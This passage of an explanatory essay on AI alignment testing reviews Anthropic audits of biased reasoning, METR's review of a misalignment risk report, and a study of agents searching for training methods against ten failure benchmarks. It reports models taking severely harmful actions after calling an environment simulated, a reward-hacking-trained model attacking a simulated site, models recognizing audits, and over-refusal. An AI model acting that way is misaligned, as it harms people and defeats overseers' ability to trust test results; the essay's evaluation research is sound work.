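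The absolute rates are hard to interpret. The auditor, another AI model, tried to draw out bad behavior, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, and an action that would be harmful on the real internet may be harmless in a simulation. But Mythos 5 had given the same justification in an environment that was not simulated.

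Anthropic also measured biased reasoning directly, using twelve scenarios and a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 to 1.7 during its reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning also reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic suspects that changes of this kind explain the improvement, but it didn't find a single cause of the original problem.

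This is some of the better evidence that training improved behavior in general. Anthropic hadn't been measuring biased reasoning across training runs before it investigated the incidents, so it is unlikely to have tuned its training to this test. The fall in biased reasoning during Opus 5's training also suggests more optimization can improve behavior nobody is directly targeting.

These results call for caution because the researchers built the scenarios to draw biased reasoning out of Mythos 5 and other released models, so models not used to choose the scenarios would tend to look somewhat better. A model late in training may also be better at recognizing an audit, which could change its score without changing its behavior elsewhere.

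Another simulation suggests that it matters what the training rewards. It was based on an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. None of the eight Claude models attacked the simulated site, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards attacked it in 38% of runs.

### An outside review of the risk

Anthropic's August report argues, among other claims about misalignment, that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It also argues that a severe, unknown misalignment affecting the models' behavior everywhere is very unlikely, partly because of how Anthropic trained them and partly because its alignment assessment didn't find one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

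METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

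If risk is low mainly because the models have limited capabilities, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that their good behavior is general. A model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whether its alignment is robust or brittle. Limited capabilities also provide less reassurance as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact parts of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review.

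### Optimizing for many tests at once

A study from Anthropic's fellowship program gives more hopeful evidence about optimizing directly for safety tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that would improve small open models' scores on tests for ten failures: flattery, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

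For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but couldn't see the test examples. Another model checked their code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

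In this study, "tight fitting" means choosing training methods by their test scores. This resembles best-of-n sampling, except that the agents choose among training methods instead of answers, with the benchmarks as the proxy. Based on the theory of proxies, we would worry that the search will find methods that exploit the benchmarks' flaws.

Chen and colleagues made this harder by using three to five benchmarks for each failure. The jailbreak benchmarks disguised harmful requests in three different ways. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap a method closed between the original model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. With four benchmarks, a method that closes 40% of the gap on each scores 0.40. One that closes 90% on three but only 1% on the fourth scores 0.29, even though its ordinary average is 0.68. A method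 that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a second benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested their choices with Petri, a tool in which another model holds open-ended conversations to draw out bad behavior. The chosen methods did better than the original models for almost every failure and conversation length. The best method for deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The larger models used for the ten failures were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

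Petri results also tended to improve as benchmark scores rose, so the search doesn't seem to have reached the point where a better proxy score means worse behavior. But when the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. A varied set of tests seems much harder to game than a single one.

The winning methods' scores are probably a little too high, because each method was the best of roughly 150 and some of its score is probably luck, as in regressional Goodhart. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it was. This inflation affects the study's comparison with people, in which the agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures those researchers addressed. The researchers also had no chance to revise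 their ideas after seeing results. The inflation matters less for the Petri results, which the team didn't use to choose the methods.

The study is good evidence that optimizing for tests can produce improvements beyond those tests. It is weaker evidence about the most capable models. In the main experiments, the agents trained models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, which are probably worse at recognizing tests than Mythos 5. The hidden benchmark also measured the same failure as the other benchmarks, so it didn't show whether training against deception would reduce, say, power seeking. In a further experiment, agents improved models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters on all ten failures together, but they optimized the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

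### What a convincing test needs

A stronger test of general alignment would leave whole types of failure out of training. A developer could train a model against nine of the ten failures in that study, test it on the tenth, and repeat this with each failure left out in turn. If behavior improved on the omitted failure every time, the improvement would be hard to explain as training to the test. The biased reasoning results come close to this, but only by accident, because nobody had thought to measure the problem earlier.

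The training data also shouldn't contain near copies of the test. Searching for shared wording will miss scenarios that have the same structure but different words. Comparing a model's internal activity on training and test prompts could find some of these. A test can influence training indirectly if developers keep using it to decide which version of a model to release. Anthropic has now made its simulated incidents a standard part of testing before release, which is sensible, but good scores will become less informative if the company starts choosing its training methods to raise them.

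Test inputs should be realistic enough that the model often believes the situation is real. Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test. The developer can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in less than about 1% of such runs. But if the model believed 285 of the runs were tests, only 15 show how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real. From those 15 alone, the developer can be 95% confident only that it would misbehave in less than about 18% of the situations it thinks are real.

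Recordings of real use, like those behind some of OpenAI's tests, provide realistic inputs but rarely contain an opportunity to do something catastrophic. Developers can partly fill this gap by making several versions of a scenario, as Anthropic did with its incident transcripts, and changing one thing at a time. They can vary how real the scenario seems or what the model appears to be permitted to do, then compare its behavior across versions. This shows what the model's good behavior depends on without relying on its account of what it believes.

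Researchers also need to check for extra refusals. They can compare models on prompts that neither refused, as OpenAI did, and add harmless requests that sound dangerous to see whether the model has become too cautious. The capability benchmarks in the study of automated researchers cover general knowledge, math and following instructions, so a model could pass all of them and still refuse many reasonable requests. Researchers also need to check for the effects of answer length. They could match the lengths of training examples, as Rao and colleagues did, and compare test answers of similar length.

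The direct test of tighter fitting suggested earlier, in which copies of one model saved during training are scored, should also meet these requirements. Anthropic's three measurements during Opus 5's training are a small example of this test. A fuller version would also track how often each copy recognized that it was being tested, and would keep some scenarios secret until training ended.
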